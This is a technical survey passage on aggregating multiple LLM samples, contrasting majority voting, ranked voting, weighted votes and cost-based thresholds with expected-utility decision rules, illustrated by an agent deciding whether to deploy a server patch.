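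A program can also draw more samples, up to a fixed limit, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) does after a split such as 2–2–1. If the model is equally likely to give either of the tied answers, though, an extra sample is no better than choosing between them at random. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) calls a random choice only slightly inferior to extra sampling, and lists declaring no consensus as another option. *DiscernBench* (2026) declares no consensus when three specialist agents each recommend a different action.

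Tie rules can also distort comparisons between methods. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) counted every tied majority vote as wrong, although a random choice would sometimes have been right. This rule may account for part of their method's 1.5-point advantage over majority voting.

### A tied vote is not indifference

An agent that maximises expected utility can also face a tie, but it loses nothing by choosing either action because both have the same expected utility. When a vote is tied, the actions can still differ in expected utility. If we read a 20–20 vote on the patch as a probability of 0.5, deploying is worth $0.5 - 0.5 \times 20 = -9.5$ and holding is worth 0, so tossing a coin loses 4.75 on average compared with holding. Deploying and holding are equally good only when the probability is 20/21, which corresponds to a vote of about 38 to 2.

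If two actions have equal expected utility, making one slightly cheaper makes it the better choice. But if the sampled answers are evenly split on whether the patch is sound, making deployment slightly cheaper will hardly change any of them, so the vote will stay tied.

### Splitting the vote

An option that loses the vote can still change which answer wins. Suppose the agent samples 40 answers about what to do, and 18 are to hold, 12 are to deploy tonight and 10 are to deploy at dawn. Hold wins, although 22 of the answers are to deploy. If the prompt had ruled out dawn and those 10 answers had been "tonight" instead, deploying tonight would have won by 22 votes to 18.

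This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that removing a losing option should not change the winner. Expected utility satisfies it because the value of holding or of deploying tonight doesn't depend on what other options are available.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a different condition that has the same name. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Softmax satisfies Luce's condition, so duplicates of one option take probability from the others. If holding and deploying have equal scores, each has a probability of one half. If deploying is listed twice with the same score, its two versions together get two thirds. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) tested this with a small model that classifies customers' requests. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option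 raised the combined probability of that option and its paraphrases from 5% to 49%.

Vote splitting is especially damaging when a question has several right answers. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, give an example in which four valid answers have a probability of 0.15 each and one invalid answer has 0.4. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the invalid answer. They also tested open models on questions about cause and effect, with eight samples per question. An invalid answer won outright in 226 (39%) of the 576 sets of samples that contained at least one valid answer.

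Agents that choose actions often have several good options. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had an agent take a vote before every action on a website. On one set of 300 tasks, success fell from 22.6% with one sample per step to 20.2% with five and 15.1% with twenty, while token use grew about 21-fold. They think the likely cause is that votes split between similar actions worded differently, even though their program tried to merge such actions before counting. The results come from a single run judged by a language model, but success fell with every increase in the number of samples. On another benchmark, voting over ten samples raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%.

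### Merging, ranking and run-offs

The obvious remedy, especially for long answers, is to merge answers that mean the same thing. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) train a few extra tokens that summarise each response as a list of numbers, then choose the response most similar to the others. Across seven benchmarks, the chosen response belonged to the largest group of equivalent answers 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 86% for a random response. On short answers, the method was about as accurate as an ordinary vote.

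However, which answers should count as the same depends on the decision, not just on how similar they are. *The Six Sigma Agent* merges outputs whose similarity exceeds a set threshold. A loose threshold would merge "deploy tonight" with "deploy at dawn", and the agent would deploy, while a strict one would keep them apart, and the agent would hold. Those two answers are the same if the only question is whether the patch is sound, but not if customers need the servers tonight.

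Merging can also strengthen a wrong answer. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove that merging wrong answers can never make a plurality vote more accurate. In their example, a model is right 30% of the time, gives no answer 10% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A vote over 16 calls is then right 7.4% of the time. If that wrong answer's 60% is instead split evenly among 32 wrong answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time. Merging therefore helps only when it combines right answers, and the program can't determine which answers are right.

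For coding tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) runs each program on a set of tests and takes the majority result, pass or fail. All failing programs count as one answer, however differently they fail, so the working ones need at least half the votes.

A program that can check answers doesn't need to group them, though nobody can run such a check on a decision like whether to deploy a patch. Vaidya and colleagues' checker tests each candidate against the rules of causal inference, and it chose a valid answer in 68.6% of the cases where an invalid one had won the vote. The same test also graded the results, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a checker that makes mistakes would perform.

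With ranked ballots, each sample lists the options in order of preference. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) tries several ways of counting the ballots, including instant run-off and the Borda count. Sakai and colleagues describe the gains over plurality as modest.

An instant run-off eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Here it eliminates dawn, which 10 samples chose. If those samples rank tonight second, the agent deploys tonight by 22 votes to 18. If they rank holding second, perhaps because nobody is on duty tonight, the agent holds by 28 to 12. Merging the two deployment options would have counted those 10 samples as support for tonight even in the second case.

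An instant run-off also satisfies independence of clones, a weaker condition than independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) attributes independence of clones to Tideman's 1987 work. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. The condition requires that adding or removing a clone should not affect whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins if none does.

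But an instant run-off can eliminate a good compromise. In the earlier vote of 16 for deploying, 14 for holding and 10 for a staged rollout, it would eliminate the staged rollout first, although that was the second choice in the other 30 votes.

The Borda count would choose the staged rollout. With three options, it gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so the staged rollout gets $10 \times 2 + 30 \times 1 = 50$ points, and neither rival can get more than 42. But the Borda count is not independent of clones, as *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out. Suppose 22 samples rank holding above both deployment times, the other 18 rank it below both, and all 40 rank tonight above dawn. Holding gets 44 points and tonight gets $18 \times 2 + 22 \times 1 = 58$, so the agent deploys tonight even though 22 samples rank holding first. Without dawn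 on the list, holding would have won by 22 to 18, so listing deployment twice helps it here, although listing an option twice can hurt it in a plurality vote.

None of these methods considers how much each outcome gains or loses. Suppose a sound patch gains 1 and a bad one loses 20. If 22 of 40 votes for deploying means a 55% probability that the patch is sound, the expected value of deploying is $0.55 - 0.45 \times 20 = -8.45$. Merging the two deployment answers would count the votes more fairly, but deployment would then win, and the result would be much worse for the company than that of the split vote.

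### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

The result can also depend on whether the program counts conclusions or the judgments behind them. Suppose the agent should deploy only if the patch is sound and the backups work, and it draws three samples:

| | Is the patch sound? | Do the backups work? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
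| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the samples are grouped by conclusion, the majority answer is that the agent should hold. If a separate vote is taken on each premise, the majority answers are that the patch is sound and that the backups work, which means the agent should deploy. Each sample is consistent, but the three majority answers are inconsistent with one another.

This is the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces its modern study to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts and credits List and Pettit with first treating it mathematically in 2002. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), the problem arose in practice when the US Supreme Court decided *Arizona v. Fulminante*.

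Medians of numerical answers can also be inconsistent with one another. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals the product of their other two estimates, but multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives €2,756 billion, while the median total is €2,900 billion.

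A program could instead count votes for complete sets of judgments, which Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule. If every sample is consistent, the winner is too. But the three sets in the table all differ, so the vote ties 1–1–1. Longer lists of judgments would match even less often.

Which vote is more accurate depends on the situation. Suppose each of three samples judges each premise correctly with probability 0.8, independently of everything else. The two votes then lead to deployment this often:

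| What is true | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one premise | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither premise | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The vote on premises leads to deployment more often in every row, which is good when both premises are true (the top row) and bad otherwise. If a wrong deployment does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, voting on premises is better overall only if both premises are true at least about five times as often as only one is. Including the bottom row would raise that threshold.

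If samples are less accurate and judge each premise correctly only 60% of the time, they recommend a justified deployment only 36% of the time. A large vote on the conclusion would then never lead to deployment, but a large vote on each premise would get both premises right.

### Voting on every step

An agent that votes before each action resembles a committee that votes on premises, because each result becomes part of the next prompt and later samples take it as given. In the example, the agent would record that the patch is sound and then that the backups work. A sample that accepts both would choose to deploy, although two of the original three would have chosen to hold off.

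Step-by-step voting has nevertheless produced a striking success. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, asks for one move at a time and keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. If the right move has probability $p$ and a single wrong one has the rest, the right move wins with probability

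$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes would leave about one expected error in the whole puzzle, and a lead of four would leave a 1.1% chance of any error.

The method suits this puzzle because the program can specify each step precisely and compare moves exactly. According to Meyerson and colleagues, a correct move must also be likely, and no incorrect move can be more likely than it. On a website, several next clicks are often reasonable, and a common mistake can leave the agent on the wrong page for the rest of the task. MAKER's success is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step voting would work for the web agents.

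### Stopping early and declining to answer

Li and Li's rule stops sampling as soon as the remaining calls can no longer change the winner. For example, if 21 of a planned 40 answers are yes, the other 19 cannot outnumber them. With a limit of 16 calls, the rule used 28–30% fewer calls and never changed the result.

Other rules save more samples by accepting a small risk of error. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, stop sampling when the evidence that the leading answer is the mode passes a threshold. With a high enough threshold and enough samples, their method finds the mode if no other answer is equally probable. Huang, Ma and Zhou, in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, show that a rule needs to track only the two highest counts and can group the rest together. In the limit, this is as efficient as tracking every answer.

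Close votes still require many samples. The number needed to identify the more probable of two answers grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their probabilities, so halving the gap quadruples the number. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the program decline to answer when its sampling budget looks too small. On grade-school mathematics, the method used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight-sample vote but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. On harder problems, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct. These experiments used a practical version of the rule that the paper's proofs don't cover.

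Declining to answer when runs disagree can raise accuracy more than voting does. Mehta tested document-searching agents and found that answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, far more than voting had. But those three models then answered only 54–62% of the questions.

A close vote can also trigger a different method. Lee and colleagues used an extra model call to choose among the proposed actions. This raised success on the 300 web tasks from 20.2% to 27.4% with five proposals, but the extra call sometimes replaced a correct action that nearly all the samples had supported. Their final method makes this call only when the votes are divided.

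Rules that stop sampling once one answer clearly leads certify that it is the answer the model gives most often, not that it is the best action. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the most common answer may be wrong. Declining to decide also has consequences. An agent that declines to decide about a patch leaves the servers unpatched, which is dangerous if attackers are already using the hole that the patch would close.

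The most common answer can also become clear long before the best action does. Suppose vote shares are calibrated and the model calls the patch sound 94% of the time. A rule that stops once the most common answer is clear will usually settle on "yes" after a handful of samples, but deploying has an expected value of $0.94 - 0.06 \times 20 = -0.26$. At 96% it would be 0.16. Telling those two cases apart would take hundreds of samples.

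## How can vote counts be used to maximise expected utility?

A program that has drawn 40 samples can treat the vote counts as evidence about the patch instead of following the majority. The simplest way is to change the lead that "yes" needs before the agent deploys, which is a single number in the scaffold. Other methods require the designer to supply more, such as a payoff table, a record of past cases or a model of how the samples err.

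### Turning a lead into odds

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.7, the samples err independently, and sound and faulty patches are equally common. A "yes" is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the patch is sound as if it is faulty. A "no" is 7/3 times as likely if the patch is faulty, so it cancels one "yes". If "yes" leads by $d$ votes, the odds that the patch is sound are

$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^d$$

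If each voter is right 70% of the time, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead, so votes of 4–0 and 22–18 both give odds of 29.6 to 1. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 advisers of this accuracy. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split.

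With the company's payoffs, deploying is better than holding when the odds are better than 20 to 1. A lead of three gives odds of 12.7 to 1 and a lead of four gives 29.6 to 1, so the agent should wait for a lead of four. That threshold is right for any ratio of harm to benefit between 12.7 and 29.6, so the company doesn't have to decide whether an outage is 15 or 25 times as bad as a fix is good.

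If sound and faulty patches are not equally common, the agent multiplies the odds from the votes by the starting odds. When nine patches in ten are sound, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and a lead of one vote raises them to 21 to 1. When only one in ten is sound, the agent needs a lead of seven votes.

If the model errs more in one direction, yes and no votes carry different weight, so the lead alone is not enough. Suppose the model says yes to 90% of sound patches and 40% of faulty ones. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the patch is sound by 2.25, and each "no" divides them by 6. With five samples, a 4–1 vote gives odds of only 4.3 to 1, so the agent should deploy only on a unanimous vote.

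### The cap from shared error

By the first formula, a vote of 26 to 14 gives odds of about 26,000 to 1 that the patch is sound. Those odds are too high for a patch that a model called sound 65% of the time, because the formula leaves out errors that the samples share.

Suppose the model leans the right way on four questions in five, where each sample is right with probability 0.7, and the wrong way on the rest, where each is right with probability 0.3. With equally common sound and faulty patches, a lead of $d$ now gives odds of

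$$\frac{4\,(7/3)^d + 1}{(7/3)^d + 4}$$

| Lead for "yes" | Odds if samples err independently | Odds if the model leans wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 879 | 3.98 |
| 12 | 26,044 | just under 4 |

A large lead shows which answer the model favours, but that answer is right only four times in five. The odds that it is right therefore never exceed 4 to 1, and no vote, however lopsided, justifies deploying. If the model favours the wrong answer on a share $e$ of questions, the odds are capped at $(1-e)/e$, which reaches 20 to 1 only when $e$ falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

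At odds of 4 to 1, deploying is worth −3.2, but the agent can still usefully choose the staged rollout, which is worth 0.44. The cap limits only what the vote adds, so a high base rate can also raise the odds above it. If 19 routine patches in 20 are sound, the odds start at 19 to 1, and even a lead of one vote raises them to 31 to 1.

### Cost-based thresholds on 28 models

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much such thresholds help. In their setting, a committee of $n$ voters accepts a proposal if at least $k$ of them approve it. Its loss is

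$$R = (1 - A_G) + \kappa A_B$$

where $A_G$ is the probability that it accepts a good proposal and $A_B$ the probability that it accepts a bad one. The weight $\kappa$ is the cost of accepting a bad proposal relative to rejecting a good one, multiplied by the odds that a proposal is bad. For the patch it is 20 if sound and faulty patches are equally common.

To represent shared error, Li and Hai give each voter a hidden score on each case,

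$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

and the voter approves when the score falls below a cutoff. $W$ is common to all the voters and $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to voter $i$ alone. Both are independent standard normal variables. The latent correlation $\rho$ is therefore 0 for independent voters and close to 1 for near-copies, and it can differ between good and bad proposals. For committees of unlike voters, the researchers estimated a separate correlation for each pair.

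If each voter is right with probability $p > 1/2$, the error of an endless majority settles at

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.84$, a single voter is wrong 20% of the time and an endless vote 17.9% of the time.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on 1,557 items. The models approved or rejected factual claims, worked mathematics solutions, short programs and answers to trick questions. Twenty were open models with up to 35 billion parameters, and the other eight included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7. They used the odd-numbered items to estimate error rates and correlations and to choose thresholds, then measured the loss on the even-numbered items, with $\kappa$ ranging from 0.25 to 4.

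On a scale where rejecting everything has a loss of 100, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Thresholds that accounted for the loss from each outcome but assumed independent errors lowered the average to 52.50, and modelling the correlations between errors as well lowered it to 50.77. About four fifths of the total 15.7% reduction came from accounting for the loss from each outcome. A designer who knows these losses and the error rates can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating correlations.

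However, cost-based thresholds reduced the loss by only 2.0% for committees of one model's samples, compared with 19.9% for committees that included different models. The latent correlation between repeated samples of one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, compared with about 0.6 for open models from different families. Three samples of one model therefore mostly vote 3–0 or 0–3, so it seldom matters whether the rule requires one approval or three.

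This result may be too pessimistic for models that reason before they answer. The main experiment asked for one-word verdicts with reasoning switched off. When five models reasoned about 200 of the factual claims, the correlation between samples of the same model on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). The estimates are also rough, since 77% of the fitted correlation tables needed adjustment to be mathematically consistent.

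Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose nine samples each approve a sound patch independently with probability 0.75. On 90% of faulty patches, each approves independently with probability 0.2, but the other 10% come with a false test report that leads every sample to approve. An 8–1 vote is then more than 13,000 times as likely for a sound patch as for a faulty one, while a 9–0 vote is slightly more likely for a faulty patch. A rule that deploys on at least $k$ votes can't accept eight and refuse nine, so the program would need a separate check for unanimity.

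### Weighting the votes

When the voters are different models, a program can also give the better ones more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weights that make the result right most often. With $K$ possible answers, a model that is right with probability $x$ gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

On a yes-or-no question, each model's vote is weighted by the log-odds that it is right, which is 2.20 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one that is right 70% of the time. The better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. If all the voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and plain majority voting is optimal. Ai and colleagues apply this result to repeated samples from one model.

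"Optimal" here means most accurate, so that result doesn't cover cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. The weights can still help in those cases, because each one is the logarithm of the odds that its vote contributes. If the 90% model and one 70% model both say yes, the odds are $9 \times 7/3 = 21$ to 1, just enough to deploy. This assumes that the models err independently once the right answer is given. If they don't, the cap from shared error applies. Measuring accuracy normally requires an answer key, but Ai and colleagues also estimate it from how often the models agree, and report that the resulting weights beat majority voting on several benchmarks.

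### Sampling states and computing the rest

Changing the threshold or the weights still limits the program to deploying or holding. To include the staged rollout, the program can ask the model only about the state of the patch, convert the sampled answers into a probability, and compute the expected utility of every action on a list. Because the model doesn't name an action, the program can choose one that isn't the best in any single state.

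Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built an early system of this kind, with the language model supplying the utilities as well. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that matter to the user's goal, such as next year's weather, with a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts the ratings to probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
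3. The program draws possible states, pairs each with every action, and has the model rank the pairs in small batches. It then fits a utility to each pair that best explains the rankings.
4. Ordinary code averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on choosing which fruit to plant and which stock to buy. On the fruit problems, it was right more often than self-consistency with the same model, especially when the list of fruits was long. With long lists, self-consistency and the other simple prompts often did worse than random guessing, because the answers reflected the optimism or pessimism of the report in the prompt. With its largest sample, DeLLMa on GPT-4 was right on 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right on 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly.

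These results are weaker support for expected utility than they look. The 120 fruit problems are all the possible lists of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year, so a method that happened to favour that year's best fruit would get many of them right. A choice also counted as right only if that fruit turned out best, so a hedge could never be right. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities, accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%. Most of GPT-4's improvement therefore came from comparing outcomes in specific imagined states rather than from the probabilities.

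### From single choices to repeated ones

DeLLMa makes one decision at a time. *PlanU* (2025) tested it with a small model on block-stacking puzzles where moves could fail at random. DeLLMa beat two prompting methods on two-step puzzles, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) handles sequences of decisions by solving the decision problem in advance. Its program sorts past conversations into a small set of states, counts how often each move led to each outcome, and computes the policy that takes the fewest conversation turns on average. In a simplified phone-support example, eight customers could not send picture messages. Six had roaming switched off and four had airplane mode on, each of which takes one turn to check. Four had the wrong network setting, which takes two turns to check. The policy starts with the check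 that has the highest probability of finding a fault per turn, so it asks about roaming first and the network setting last. That order takes 21 turns over the eight customers, and the other five orders take 22 to 30.

On a phone-support benchmark with simulated customers, this method raised the share of tasks solved by the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 29% to 96%, with 93% fewer model calls. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% on its own, and with the method it solved two more tasks at about 2% of the cost. Vatsa and Eiers found that success depended mainly on making every check, in almost any order, so not all of the improvement came from optimising. On its own, Qwen often passed the customer to a human before trying every check.

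A separate simulated coding task tested expected utility more directly, because the true probabilities were known. Vatsa and Eiers asked a model to estimate them and gave the estimates to a solver. The solver did as well as it would have with the true probabilities, while the model did worse when it chose for itself, even though its estimates were good enough to choose well. Adding the solver helped little with fixing bugs in a mathematics library, where most of the work is writing code rather than choosing among known moves.

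### A controller that holds beliefs and costs

A more ambitious scaffold keeps a running probability for each state and updates it after every model call. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system built on language models should do its Bayesian reasoning in this scaffold rather than in the models. Making the models themselves update by Bayes' rule takes a lot of compute, and tests often find that their predictions violate the rule. A model's next-token probabilities can also be concentrated on a few options while the system is still unsure about the relevant fact, such as whether a program will pass its tests. The scaffold can track the probability of that fact and treat each model output as noisy evidence about it.

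If $r(y)$ is the controller's probability for state $y$ and a source sends message $z$, the update is

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \propto r(y)\,P(z \mid y)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. A smaller $\alpha$ gives less weight to a source that is unreliable or repeats itself. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the patch's lead of 12 gives odds of 12.7 to 1 instead of 26,000 to 1. The odds still grow with the lead, only more slowly, and a lead of 48 would bring them back to 26,000 to 1. Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest adding a hidden variable for the error that one agent's messages share, which produced the cap of 4 to 1.

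The controller then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and gathers more evidence only if the expected improvement exceeds the utility lost in gathering it. At odds of 4 to 1 that the patch is sound, the staged rollout has an expected utility of 0.44. More samples would almost certainly not change these odds, so they would add almost no expected utility. Suppose a trial on a spare server passes every sound patch and catches 90% of faulty ones. If the agent starts a staged rollout after a pass and holds after a failure, its expected utility is $0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.02 \times 1 = 0.62$. The trial is therefore worth running if the utility lost by running it is less than 0.18. An engineer who could always tell whether a patch is sound would raise the expected utility to 0.8, so the agent should escalate to that engineer if the utility lost through the review is less than 0.36.

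Papamarkou and colleagues answer three alternative views. Some researchers would rather make the models Bayesian, but a system with such a model would still have to weigh consequences and choose actions. Others think that good prompts and fixed workflows are enough. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that these work well for short, low-stakes tasks and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds them back, but they expect this to change as tasks get longer and errors build up. Their reply to a third group, which prefers methods that need no explicit beliefs, such as reinforcement learning or planning for the worst case, is that explicit beliefs make it easier to decide when to seek more information, abstain or call a person. The paper offers design patterns but no experiments, so these replies are still predictions.

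*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) provides some evidence for moving decisions into code, whether or not the code is Bayesian. A small IBM model had to create calendar events from incomplete requests, with a decision each time about whether to ask a question or go ahead. When all four details were missing, the model succeeded in 10% of runs if it made that decision itself, and in every run if it only judged whether the details were complete and a fixed rule chose between asking and going ahead. In one scenario of a harder search task, the success rate was 35% with the rule in the prompt and 100% with the rule in code.

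Keeping the decision rule separate from the model also makes faults easier to find. When a Llama model failed with one detail missing, Sun could see that the rule had correctly chosen to ask but the model had asked about a detail it already had. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar controller that compares answering, retrieving, verifying and stopping on one utility scale.

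### Abstaining and escalating by cost

Language models often ignore penalties stated in a prompt, so it is safer to put the abstention rule in the scaffold. Moon tried this with open models by asking each one, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was correct. The scaffold used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was correct, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore can't increase the number of answers given, which was not guaranteed when the models were only prompted.

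The scores depended on where the known answers came from. With a threshold of 0.5 and known answers from the test questions themselves, the external threshold beat a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply. It did worse than that prompt when the threshold was 0.75 and the known answers came from a different trivia collection than the test questions.

Some systems escalate cases without weighing how harmful each kind of error is. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) replaces a fixed vote with sampling that continues until one label is clearly the most common. If the budget runs out first, the case goes to another agent and eventually to a clinician. On 161 examples, excluding cases passed to a person, the system wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe texts, compared with 15.9% for a single call. It missed about as many dangerous texts as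 the single call, although the researchers consider those the worse error. The rule requires the same evidence for "safe" as for "unsafe", whereas a rule that weighed the harm of each error would require a larger lead for "safe".

Abstaining also needs a penalty. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) check scientific claims, assuming that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one and that abstaining carries no penalty. If right answers also earn no reward, a system that minimises expected loss has no reason ever to answer. The researchers avoid this by also tracking the share of questions answered. An agent that patches servers could instead count each day of delay as a loss.

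### What the calculation needs from people

An expected-utility calculation with the wrong payoffs will produce the same error every time. In DeLLMa, the model's preferences between outcomes matched those of human judges in 65% to 70% of comparisons, while the judges, who were the paper's authors, agreed with one another in 77.5%. If a payoff is missing, the program should stop and prompt for it. Yamin and colleagues trained small models to recognise when a decision lacks an error cost and to identify the missing figure. Five of the six models did best when one copy checked that the costs were complete and another made the decision.

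Estimating the probabilities requires a record of similar cases with known outcomes, because the cap depends on how often the model favours the wrong answer. A company without such a record can still work out how reliable the model would have to be for the agent to deploy a patch. If the model would have to be wrong on fewer than one patch in 21, the company may decide to allow at most a staged rollout.

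Someone must also list the possible actions, and DeLLMa leaves this to the user. The samples can be a source of actions, much as they supply the candidates in minimum Bayes risk decoding. The program can collect possible actions from all 40 samples and compute the expected utility of each, regardless of how often it appears. A good hedge is then considered even if it appears in only one sample.

### When a plain vote is enough

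When zero-one utility fits the task, as in an arithmetic test, a payoff table would add nothing to the vote count. A vote is also reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, since estimating how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often it occurs might take more work than better decisions would save.

Following a simple majority can maximise expected utility even when one error is much worse than the other, if the base rate offsets the difference. Suppose 20 of every 21 routine updates are sound and a faulty one is 20 times as bad as a sound one is good. Before any votes, deploying and holding have the same expected utility, so any lead for "yes" makes deploying better, provided that the model is right more often than not and equally accurate on sound and faulty updates. For an experimental patch that is as likely to be faulty as sound, the vote alone would have to provide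 odds of 20 to 1 that the patch is sound.
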